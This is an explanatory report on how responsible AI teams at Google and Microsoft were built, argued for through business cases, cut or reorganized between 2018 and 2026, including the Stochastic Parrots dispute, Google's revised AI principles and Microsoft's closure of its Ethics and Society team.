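# What happens to responsible AI teams when safety is sold as competitive advantage

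## What responsible AI teams are and how they grew

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work companies do to find, measure and reduce the harms of their AI systems. Those harms include biased decisions, loss of privacy, misuse by outsiders and, in the most capable models, dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. An RAI team is a group inside a company whose main job is this work. Companies have named such teams after ethics, responsibility, integrity, alignment or safety, and they rename them often, so a team's name is a poor guide to what its staff do.

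Large technology companies built most of their first responsible AI (RAI) teams in the late 2010s and began cutting them in 2022. People on these teams often defended their work with a business case, arguing that responsible AI makes or saves money by winning customers, improving products, or avoiding fines, lawsuits and bad press. Some companies also present safety as a competitive advantage, claiming that being safer than their rivals wins them customers, staff or political standing. It is unclear whether such arguments kept companies from cutting RAI teams, changed what the teams worked on, or made little difference to either.

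### The work

For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) read 79 postings for responsible AI jobs from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Employers most often wanted technical researchers (24 postings), followed by researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences (14). The other postings were mainly for data scientists, engineers, managers, directors and policy analysts.

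Responsible AI teams spend much of their time reviewing products before launch. They work out whom a new feature could harm and tell the product team what to change. Some members write the company's internal rules, turning a principle such as fairness, or a new law, into steps engineers can follow. Researchers on the team study problems that nobody yet knows how to fix and publish some of the results.

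Testing for bias is more technical. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. A data scientist takes past applicants who repaid their loans, splits them by sex and counts how many in each group the model would have turned down. If it rejects 5 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women, she has found and measured a harm. A team can do a great deal of this measurement without doing any mitigation. Mitigation means changing the product to shrink the gap, perhaps by collecting better data or retraining the model, and it requires the time and consent of the engineers who run the model.

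Responsible AI teams also do red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. One person interviewed for *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) described the mindset as asking "How can somebody abuse this product?" *Owning Ethics* studied people it called "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying that whoever is responsible for a project owns it. On a given day, an ethics owner might speak at an industry conference, run a closed workshop with her counterparts at other companies, write an academic paper or check one of her employer's products.

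Some of this makes RAI staff unpopular. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* pointed out that they have to say "no" or "slow down" to colleagues who often don't want to hear it, and that a risk they put in writing can later surface in a lawsuit.

Where responsible AI staff sit in a company matters a good deal. A central team serves the whole company from outside the product groups, while embedded staff work inside a product group and report to its managers. Central staff can criticize a product without criticizing their own boss's launch date, and they can spot the same fault in several products. But they are few and often get involved late. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a director at a large technology company said he had never needed his company's fairness team, since small teams could not keep auditing every product.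 Academics had repeatedly criticized that company's algorithms for racial bias. Embedded staff know the product and can shape it early, but they answer to a manager whose own success depends on shipping it.

When a company dissolves its central responsible AI team and announces that responsibility now lies with the product groups, whether the change is good or bad depends on whether someone in those groups still has responsible AI as a main job and can delay a launch.

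### From public anger to job titles

Companies created the first responsible AI jobs largely in response to scandal. After the 2016 US presidential election, critics accused Facebook of letting foreign governments spread propaganda to American voters. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using Facebook users' data in political campaigns. Researchers and journalists exposed racial bias in the error rates of facial recognition and of software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will flee before trial. Tech employees objected to building tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. The Financial Times chose "techlash" as its word for 2018.

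Companies responded by publishing AI principles, short public pledges to values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and by hiring people to carry them out. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, date most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to 2018. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed gave outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, described the job as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices" while protecting the company's bottom line.

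Responsible AI (RAI) grew faster on paper than in staff. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people doing RAI work at 19 organizations. Eleven of them did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most often, they described organizations that acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. An employer that hires under pressure has a reason to stop when the pressure eases, or when the hiring fails to relieve it. Katie Harbath, a former director of public policy at Facebook, made the second point in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023), a CNN report on the layoffs that followed. She said companies had built up their safety teams and the criticism had continued, so chief executives were bound to ask, "is this worth the investment?"

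### Three ways to say that ethics pays

The business case is an answer to that question, and it comes in different forms that people tend to run together.

One form is about winning customers. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that removes bias from a system trained on outdated data and so attracts buyers it had been missing. Another is about improving the product. Kate, a practitioner in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." The third is about avoiding loss. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money".

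Bevilacqua and colleagues quantify the argument as a return on investment, (B − I) / I, where I is what the company spends and B is the sum of later benefits, each discounted to present value. In their toy example, a company with revenue of $100 million spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks. The European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, allowed fines of up to 6 percent of revenue, so the company avoids a $6 million fine a year later, worth $5.4 million today at a discount of 10 percent. Subtracting the $1 million investment leaves a gain of $4.4 million, a return of 440 percent.

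The example assumes that the company would be fined without the platform. If the chance of that fine were below about 19 percent, the company would lose money on the platform. A harm that no law punishes and no customer notices adds nothing to B, however bad it is. Bevilacqua and colleagues also count benefits such as a better reputation and skills that may prove useful later, but their numbers are hypothetical. They explain how a manager could justify the spending, but they don't show that it returns more than it costs. Three of the five work for IBM, which builds software for identifying and mitigating AI risks.

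Each form also has a weakness. Customers reward safety only if they can tell which product is safer. The appeal to quality fails when the fairer product ships later or costs more. The fear of loss requires a credible threat, and as of early 2023 American lawmakers had passed few new rules.

The audience for the argument also differs. A company sells safety outward to customers, while RAI staff sell it inward to their own managers. Either can succeed without the other, since a company can advertise safety even if no manager accepts the staff's argument, and staff can win a budget with a case that customers never hear. Both kinds of argument came from Twitch, the streaming service that Amazon owns, within months. According to the Washington Post (2023), a manager on its RAI team told streamers at the company's conference that Twitch was committed to being "a leader in this area of responsible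 and fair recommendations". Twitch laid the team off in March 2023. One former member then advised ethics researchers still in the industry to show employers that listening to them avoids trouble and makes more money.

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for advertising a commitment to ethics that changes little in products or decisions. An example would be a company that publishes principles and a blog post about fairness, then launches everything on schedule as before. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Twitch is a less clear case, because it did employ people to study its algorithms before it dropped that commitment.

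Decoupling is a broader term, and it can happen without bad faith. It means a gap between an organization's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended results. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with schools. A principal introduces a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom, so teachers may carry on as before. Or the teachers follow the policy faithfully, but nobody checks whether the pupils learn more. The AI equivalents are a fairness review that product teams skip, and one that they complete every time but that leaves the model's errors as lopsided as before.

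### Counting the cuts

Technology companies cut more than 300,000 jobs between 2022 and late March 2023, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) in Fortune. On March 29, 2023, the Financial Times reported in *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all cut responsible AI staff. The number was "in the dozens", a small fraction of the tens of thousands of people those and other companies had laid off. Press reports on individual teams give a similar total of roughly 50 people, with fewer than 10 roles cut at Microsoft, about 20 at Meta, some 17 at Twitter and a handful at Twitch. That total excludes Google, which gave no number, and the later breakups of teams at Meta and OpenAI.

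The small fraction is easy to misread because RAI teams were so small that they could all disappear without noticeably changing the total. It is better to compare an RAI team with the rest of its company. Twitch laid off about 16 percent of its employees (400 of 2,500) but its entire RAI team.

The companies disputed the overall picture more than the individual facts. A Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate" and that the company was still investing in its RAI teams. Meta replied that most members of the team it had dissolved were still employees and now worked directly with product groups. Microsoft pointed to the "hundreds" of people it still had working on responsible AI. The Financial Times reported that these people work in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, but Microsoft's statement to Fortune describes a very different organization, in which they are spread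 across the company and only some work in that office. OpenAI, by contrast, told the Washington Post that it was expanding its teams for policy research, alignment, and trust and safety.

Outsiders can't settle such disputes, because companies rarely publish the figures and nobody agrees on whom to count, such as whether to include content moderators. A list of job titles would miss the volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues met in 2019, as well as an engineer who spends one day a week on bias. When a company moves people from a central team into product groups, it can truthfully report no loss of staff even if their work has changed completely. Many insiders aren't free to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements. The press counts are good evidence that particular teams closed, but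 not of how much RAI work a company still does.

### What the business case might have done

The protection claim is that the business case kept RAI teams funded and influential when managers would otherwise have cut them. The strongest support for this claim is the way companies set budgets. A team that depends on an executive's goodwill loses that protection when the executive leaves. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until the layoffs of November 2022, told the Washington Post that AI ethics is "seen as a cost center, not a revenue center". If companies cut these teams for that reason, showing how their work brings in revenue should protect them.

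Those who hold the narrowing claim accept that the business case can win funding, but they argue that it shifts RAI work, without anyone having to order it, toward what is cheap, visible or legally required, and away from harms that cost money to fix. A manager who funds a team to save money will ask it to work where the savings are. Ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues of pressure to adopt only practices that leave profits unharmed, and a research leader said colleagues don't follow a process they see as a roadblock, "because they don't have to".

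The no-difference claim holds that other things decided the fate of these teams, regardless of how their work was framed. Its best evidence is that the cuts of 2022 and 2023 coincided with a downturn, a change of owner at Twitter and a race to release chatbots. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Duffy that Twitter's cuts "provided cover" for other companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other staff, a rule that would favor engineers whatever the business case for anyone's work. The Twitch figures fit the claim less easily, since a layoff that ignored the nature of the work would rarely remove a whole team while sparing five-sixths of the company. A defender can reply that managers under pressure cut whatever is furthest from the core product, and that no argument would have moved RAI any closer.

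The claims lead to different expectations about who goes and what the rest do afterwards.

| If this claim is right | Managers cut | The survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Teams that cannot tie their work to sales, product quality or avoided losses | Keep their influence, including the power to delay a launch over a harm that is costly to fix |
| Narrowing | Teams whose findings are expensive to act on or embarrassing to publish | Test, document and comply with the law; they measure many harms and mitigate the cheap ones |
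| No difference | Teams that happen to be in the path of a layoff, a new leader or a change of strategy, with or without a business case | Do what law, competition or the new leadership demands, in much the same way wherever those pressures are alike |

A business case can both protect a responsible AI team and narrow its work, and the team may survive precisely because it gave up the work that cost the company money. Survival alone therefore proves little. Better evidence is whether the remaining staff ever stop or change a product at real expense to the company. To test whether a business case protects teams at all, one would want to compare two teams in the same company and the same round of layoffs, only one of which had a good business case. Such pairs are rare, and even they can mislead, because a manager who has decided to keep a team for some other reason can easily find a business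 case for it afterwards.

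## Google from its 2018 principles to the 2026 move into global affairs

Google wrote its AI principles after its employees protested a military contract. In 2017 it had agreed to help the US Department of Defense analyze drone footage under Project Maven. When word spread inside the company in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In early June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later Pichai published the principles.

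Google's 2018 principles set out seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed four kinds of technology that Google would not build, including weapons, surveillance that breaks international norms, and technology likely to cause overall harm. Google could still build technology in the last category if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons had no such exception, although Pichai said Google would still work with the military on things like cybersecurity and recruitment.

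In December 2018 Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs division (home to its lobbying and public policy work), described the company's process for applying its AI principles to new products and deals. A Responsible Innovation team of ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and others made the first assessment. Senior experts from around the company took on harder questions, and a council of executives decided the hardest. Walker said Google had already completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects went ahead. Google changed some, such as research on lip-reading software, and stopped a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that Google Cloud decided not to sell for the time being.

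The few that stopped matter most here, because Amazon and Microsoft were selling facial recognition at the time. The Reuters report *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Dave and Dastin, 2021) describes another case, in which Google Cloud turned away a financial firm in 2020 that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to, because the system might have reproduced bias by race and gender. So Google could lose a paying customer because of the process. The Responsible Innovation team could argue against a project, but executives made the final decision. Outsiders had even less say. Google announced an external advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members.

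The business case for these reviews was obvious in 2018. Google had lost a contract and some employees over Maven and faced months of bad press, and a review that caught a similar project early would be a small burden by comparison.

### The Ethical AI team and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's best-known ethicists worked in a different part of the company. Margaret Mitchell had founded the Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen, and led it with Timnit Gebru. The team belonged to Google Research and reported through research managers to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work. Gebru was known for *Gender Shades* (2018), a paper she wrote with Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that it misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

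The Ethical AI team could not block a product. Its influence came from publishing, and some of what it published was useful to the business. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Customers can use them to choose between models. Google Cloud began issuing them for some of its own products the same year.

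*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Gebru, Mitchell, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others, ended this arrangement. They questioned whether language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of writing, had grown too big. Training them used a great deal of energy. Their training text overrepresented the people who write most on the internet. For example, OpenAI had chosen web pages for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where two-thirds of American users were men. The models also produced fluent text without understanding it, as a parrot does, so readers could easily mistake it for the words of someone who meant them. This was awkward for Google, which had announced that autumn that it used its language model BERT on almost every search in English.

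Google and Gebru agree on the outline of what happened. She submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020, and in November her managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that she learn who had reviewed the paper, and said that if they weren't met she would work out a date to leave. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

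Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He wrote that it came in a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks' notice, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google routinely approved papers on shorter notice. Gebru complained that she received the feedback in a confidential document and wasn't allowed to know who wrote it.

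Dean had a point about energy. The paper repeated an estimate that designing and training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues (2021), including Dean, later calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the true figure in Google's data centers was 88 times lower. But an error like that is a reason to ask for a revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021. Google's concerns about its researchers' papers also went beyond accuracy. Dastin and Dave (2020) reported for Reuters that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three cases, they reported, managers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

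Mitchell defended Gebru publicly and, according to press reports at the time, used a script to search her own work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

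The difference between reviewing products and publishing research only partly explains why Google tolerated some ethicists and got rid of others. A reviewer who warns a product team in private may spare the company bad publicity, which is easy to justify as a saving, while Gebru and Mitchell's paper made headlines about a technology Google was building its business on. Yet a year later DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google had bought in 2014 and that still largely ran itself, published many of the same warnings. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and others there, listed 21 risks, including biased output and environmental harm. DeepMind released the paper alongside its own large language model, Gopher.

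DeepMind had different managers, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the two papers serve different purposes. A list of risks helps a lab launch a model more carefully, while *Stochastic Parrots* asked whether anyone should be building larger models at all. If a company has already decided to build them, it is hard to make a business case for employing someone who asks that question.

### Growth, then Bard

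On February 18, 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that its responsible AI researchers, including what was left of the Ethical AI team, would work under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president who reported to Dean. At a Wall Street Journal event that May, Croak argued that responsible AI was fundamental to the good of the business and that unethical AI severely damaged a company's brand. She also announced plans to double the group to 200 researchers.

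This is about the strongest evidence for the protection claim at Google, since an executive made the argument and Google promised to expand the team. But the promise followed half a year of terrible publicity, when the harm from ethics scandals was already obvious. Google may have been reacting to the scandal itself, in which case Croak's argument explained the decision but didn't cause it.

In early 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google hurried out a rival chatbot called Bard. Alba and Love (2023) reported in a Bloomberg investigation, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, that members of the Responsible Innovation team had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, had overruled them. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it up to senior leaders, who decided on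 a limited, experimental launch.

Alba and Love also described a meeting a few months earlier at which Gennai told her staff that compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety still required a perfect score, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough to launch. The narrowing claim predicts this pattern, in which standards hold for the harm with the most severe legal and public consequences and drop for one that a company can more easily tolerate.

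### Two moves in 2024

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Fortune (2023) reported that Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika, senior vice president for technology and society. This put Croak's researchers in a different organization from the people building Google's most important models.

*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team of about 30, left her post in January 2024, and that Google split the team in two. A spokesperson said that 10 percent of the staff, about three people, would stay where they were. The rest moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Both teams already belonged to global affairs, so the top of the reporting line didn't change. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics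 Watchdog*, a summary of the same story, places Responsible Innovation in that division's compliance office.

The work may still have changed a lot, because reviewers under the AI principles assess whether Google should launch something at all, while trust and safety teams mostly deal with people who misuse what Google has launched. A spokesperson said the reviewers' work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. OODA Loop noted that Pichai had put responsible AI development at the top of the company's 2024 priorities that same month.

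In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind after all, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google's *Building for our AI future* also gave a commercial reason, saying the company needed to be "best in class" at deploying trustworthy products for users and customers. Croak's business case had warned of damage to the brand, but Google was now presenting safety as part of what it sold.

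DeepMind's own review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, assesses the lab's research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists its chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The lab also employed people to test models for danger before release. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described their approach that April in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* and called such testing a "critical but developing field". A lab that wants to release a powerful model needs this testing, so the business case for it is much easier to make than the case for *Stochastic Parrots*.

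Safety was also useful for keeping staff. At a 2024 meeting where DeepMind employees pressed executives about military contracts, Ibrahim said she had joined Google and stayed because of its record on safe and responsible AI. Perrigo reported this in TIME from notes taken at the meeting.

Working closer to the models did not guarantee that the public learned about their risks on time. Mitchell's team had invented model cards so that people could judge a model before relying on it, but Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who found the card "meager" and "worrisome".

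### Google rewrites the principles

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of technologies it would not build. In a blog post, Manyika and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, justified the new approach by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In a progress report published that month, Google (2025) explained the change more blandly, saying its approach had evolved with its products, its users' needs and "the external environment".

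The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. They commit Google to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In 2018 Google applied a similar test to harm in general but excluded weapons whatever the benefits, and since 2025 the test has covered weapons too.

Under a ban, even a junior employee reviewing a deal can point to the rule, and the executive who wants the deal has to explain why it doesn't apply. When the decision depends on weighing benefits against risks, the reviewer has to win an argument with colleagues who expect revenue from the deal, and the company's leaders decide who won.

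In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, which the old list might have covered. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A former DeepMind employee described in Transformer how he had tried to stop it and then quit. He complained that prominent researchers who had campaigned against autonomous weapons stayed publicly silent when opposing them meant standing up to the US government. A staff revolt over a Pentagon contract had led to the weapons ban in 2018, but by 2026 protesters could no longer appeal to that ban and, if his account is right, had few prominent allies.

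### The 2026 move into global affairs

Google was behind its rivals that summer. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that co-founder Sergey Brin had used an April town hall to urge DeepMind to move faster. By August the company had delayed its next flagship Gemini model. On August 5 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over, reporting to Pichai and overseeing both the Gemini models and the Gemini app. In the messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis (2026) published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", and neither man mentioned the responsibility team.

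Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google was moving that team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the date.

According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a brief on Woo's story, the team tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how chatbots affect their users' minds. The weapons testing has a strong business case, since no company wants to tell a government that it skipped such tests. The psychological research is riskier for Google. The Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, and a finding that heavy use harms some of them might require changes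 that reduce use.

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* and DIGITIMES both mention a further fear that the team would become worse at spotting threats in new models.

The worry about access is easier to assess. Testers need early versions of a model, and they need to know what engineers plan to train next, which they learn largely by working alongside them. A reorganization can break those relationships even if the testers keep every formal permission. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary and so weak evidence, says the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. That would let the team run its tests, but it would still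 need to hear from engineers when a risky new feature is close to launch.

The effect on independence is harder to judge, because the move increases it in one respect. Inside DeepMind, the team ultimately answers to Kavukcuoglu, whose job is to release Gemini models. In global affairs it would no longer answer to him, which is the usual advantage of a central team. Responsible Innovation had also worked from global affairs, reviewing products under the AI principles.

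But global affairs also has reason to dislike bad news, because its lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe enough to need little regulation. A test showing that Gemini gives useful help with a biological weapon would make that harder. Someone might suppress such a result, but the greater danger is that managers would gradually favor tests with results they can show to a minister. Whether this happens depends on whom the team's head reports to and whether the people deciding on a launch must hear from the team first. Before the move, King could raise a concern in the council she co-chaired with the lab's chief operating officer. It isn't clear what will happen to that arrangement.

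According to Shopifreaks, Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products. This reason has some substance, because Google had been running two responsibility organizations. In February, Laurie Richardson signed the company's annual report on its work, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), as head of trust and safety, and King signed it as head of responsibility at DeepMind. The move would put both groups in one division.

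This is also the opposite of what Google argued in April 2024, when it wanted responsible AI staff near the people building the models. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but Google has used both, less than two and a half years apart, to justify moving responsible AI staff in opposite directions. This supports the no-difference claim. The 2024 move followed the merger of Google's AI labs and the 2026 move followed a change of leadership at DeepMind, so Google may have decided to restructure before it came up with the rationale.

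Some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to research groups that were remaining in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Daily News reports that teams working on model behavior, privacy and security will stay in the lab, so safety work could evidently continue there. A company putting Gemini into everything it makes may need a larger central team than a lab releasing one or two chatbots, but that doesn't explain why Google refused the transfers.

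The reports of the move appeared in the last week of August, before it was due. It is unclear whether Google completed it on schedule, or whether it has since released any model without the testers seeing it first.

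## Microsoft closes one ethics team and keeps another

In 2022 Microsoft had two responsible AI groups. The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, wrote the company's rules for AI and reviewed its riskiest uses. The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply those rules to products. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, and kept the Office. Comparing the two groups is about as close to a controlled comparison as is available on this subject, although they differed in more than their business cases.

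Ethics and Society was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product could hurt people, while there was still time to change it.

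The Office had more formal power. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must submit a project to its Sensitive Uses program if the AI could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Reviewers then set requirements for the project.

The two groups also reported to different executives. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office, reports to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and former general counsel. Ethics and Society was part of the AI organization and reported to John Montgomery, a corporate vice president responsible for shipping products.

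### The recorded meeting

In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of Ethics and Society to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people on the team. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which Montgomery explained the decision. He said chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed".

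One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft had already done to society. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". He assured the group that the team was "evolving" and not going away, and that more of its energy would go into the product teams. The seven who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

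The pressure came from the money at stake. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and when it relaunched its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology in early 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

### A warning about artists

Bing Image Creator shows how much influence the team had. The tool uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. In 2022 the team's researchers found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They wrote in a memo that probably few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

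In the memo, the team warned that artists' complaints would bring bad publicity, and called the risk serious enough to need fixing "before it damages Microsoft's brand". The team had put an ethical objection in commercial terms, and Microsoft closed it anyway. That counts against the simplest version of the protection claim, that a team is safe once it learns to make a business case.

The researchers proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace where a search for an artist would bring up work for sale. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other, smaller changes.

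The argument probably failed because blocking artists' names would have made the product less appealing immediately, while damage to the brand was only a prediction. Copyright also generally protects particular works and not an artist's style, so many of the artists would have had little basis to sue. Training on their work was a bigger legal risk. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million Getty images without permission.

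Microsoft later acted on copyright, but mostly to protect its customers. In 2023 it promised to defend commercial customers in copyright lawsuits over the output of its AI products, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the required safeguards. By 2026 Bing Image Creator included Microsoft's own image model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists the key risks identified by the model's developers as explicit violence, nudity and child safety. The list does not include harm to artists' livelihoods. Microsoft did publish a summary of the previous version's training data, in line with a Californian law and a European code of practice.

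This seems to fit the narrowing claim, because Microsoft dealt with the parts of the problem that involved customers or the law. But closing the team can't have caused the narrowing, since Microsoft had passed over the two main proposals while the team still existed.

### What Microsoft said, and what its figures show

Microsoft first answered the criticism in March 2023. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that over six years the company had expanded the Office of Responsible AI and the number of people in product teams dedicated to upholding its AI principles.

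Crampton replied more fully that May in a Microsoft blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that nearly 350 people across policy, engineering, research and sales worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. Microsoft had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams, and had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. Closing what was left of Ethics and Society affected seven people.

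Crampton argued that no single team or discipline could have done the job. Microsoft had organized this work as it did privacy, security and accessibility, with a senior leader for responsible AI in each core business group and a network of "champions" who advise their colleagues. Crampton was not a neutral judge, since she ran the team that survived. She also promised that Microsoft would hire more people and assign more of them full time, and readers can check that promise against the company's later reports. The review counts below come from those reports, including the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

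| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| People working on responsible AI | Nearly 350 (May 2023) | Over 400 (end of 2023) |
| Those working on it full time | 129 | More than half of the 400 |
| Sensitive Uses cases | 300 (2023) | Over 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| Reviews of generative AI products and features | Over 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| Operations by the central AI Red Team | 67 (2024) | Over 100 (2025) |

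Microsoft kept the promise, at least in 2023. Its full-time responsible AI staff grew by at least 70 people in about eight months, ten times the number it had laid off from Ethics and Society. The additions included existing employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

Responsible AI staff still make up a small share of Microsoft's AI workforce, no more than 4 percent according to *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. The estimate is rough because it assumes the equivalent of 300 full-time responsible AI staff and divides by an outside firm's count of 7,133 AI employees from March 2023.

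Reviews grew faster than staff in 2023. Microsoft had received over 900 Sensitive Uses submissions by its 2024 report and over 1,900 by June 2026. If the first total runs to the end of 2023, the program handled about 370 cases a year from then to mid-2025 and over 450 in the following year. Generative AI reviews, which cover ordinary launches as well as sensitive ones, now average about ten per working day.

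Many of those ten must be fairly light. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software sends them the requirements that apply. The totals measure how busy the reviewers are, and a product that passes easily adds as much to them as one that reviewers make a team rebuild.

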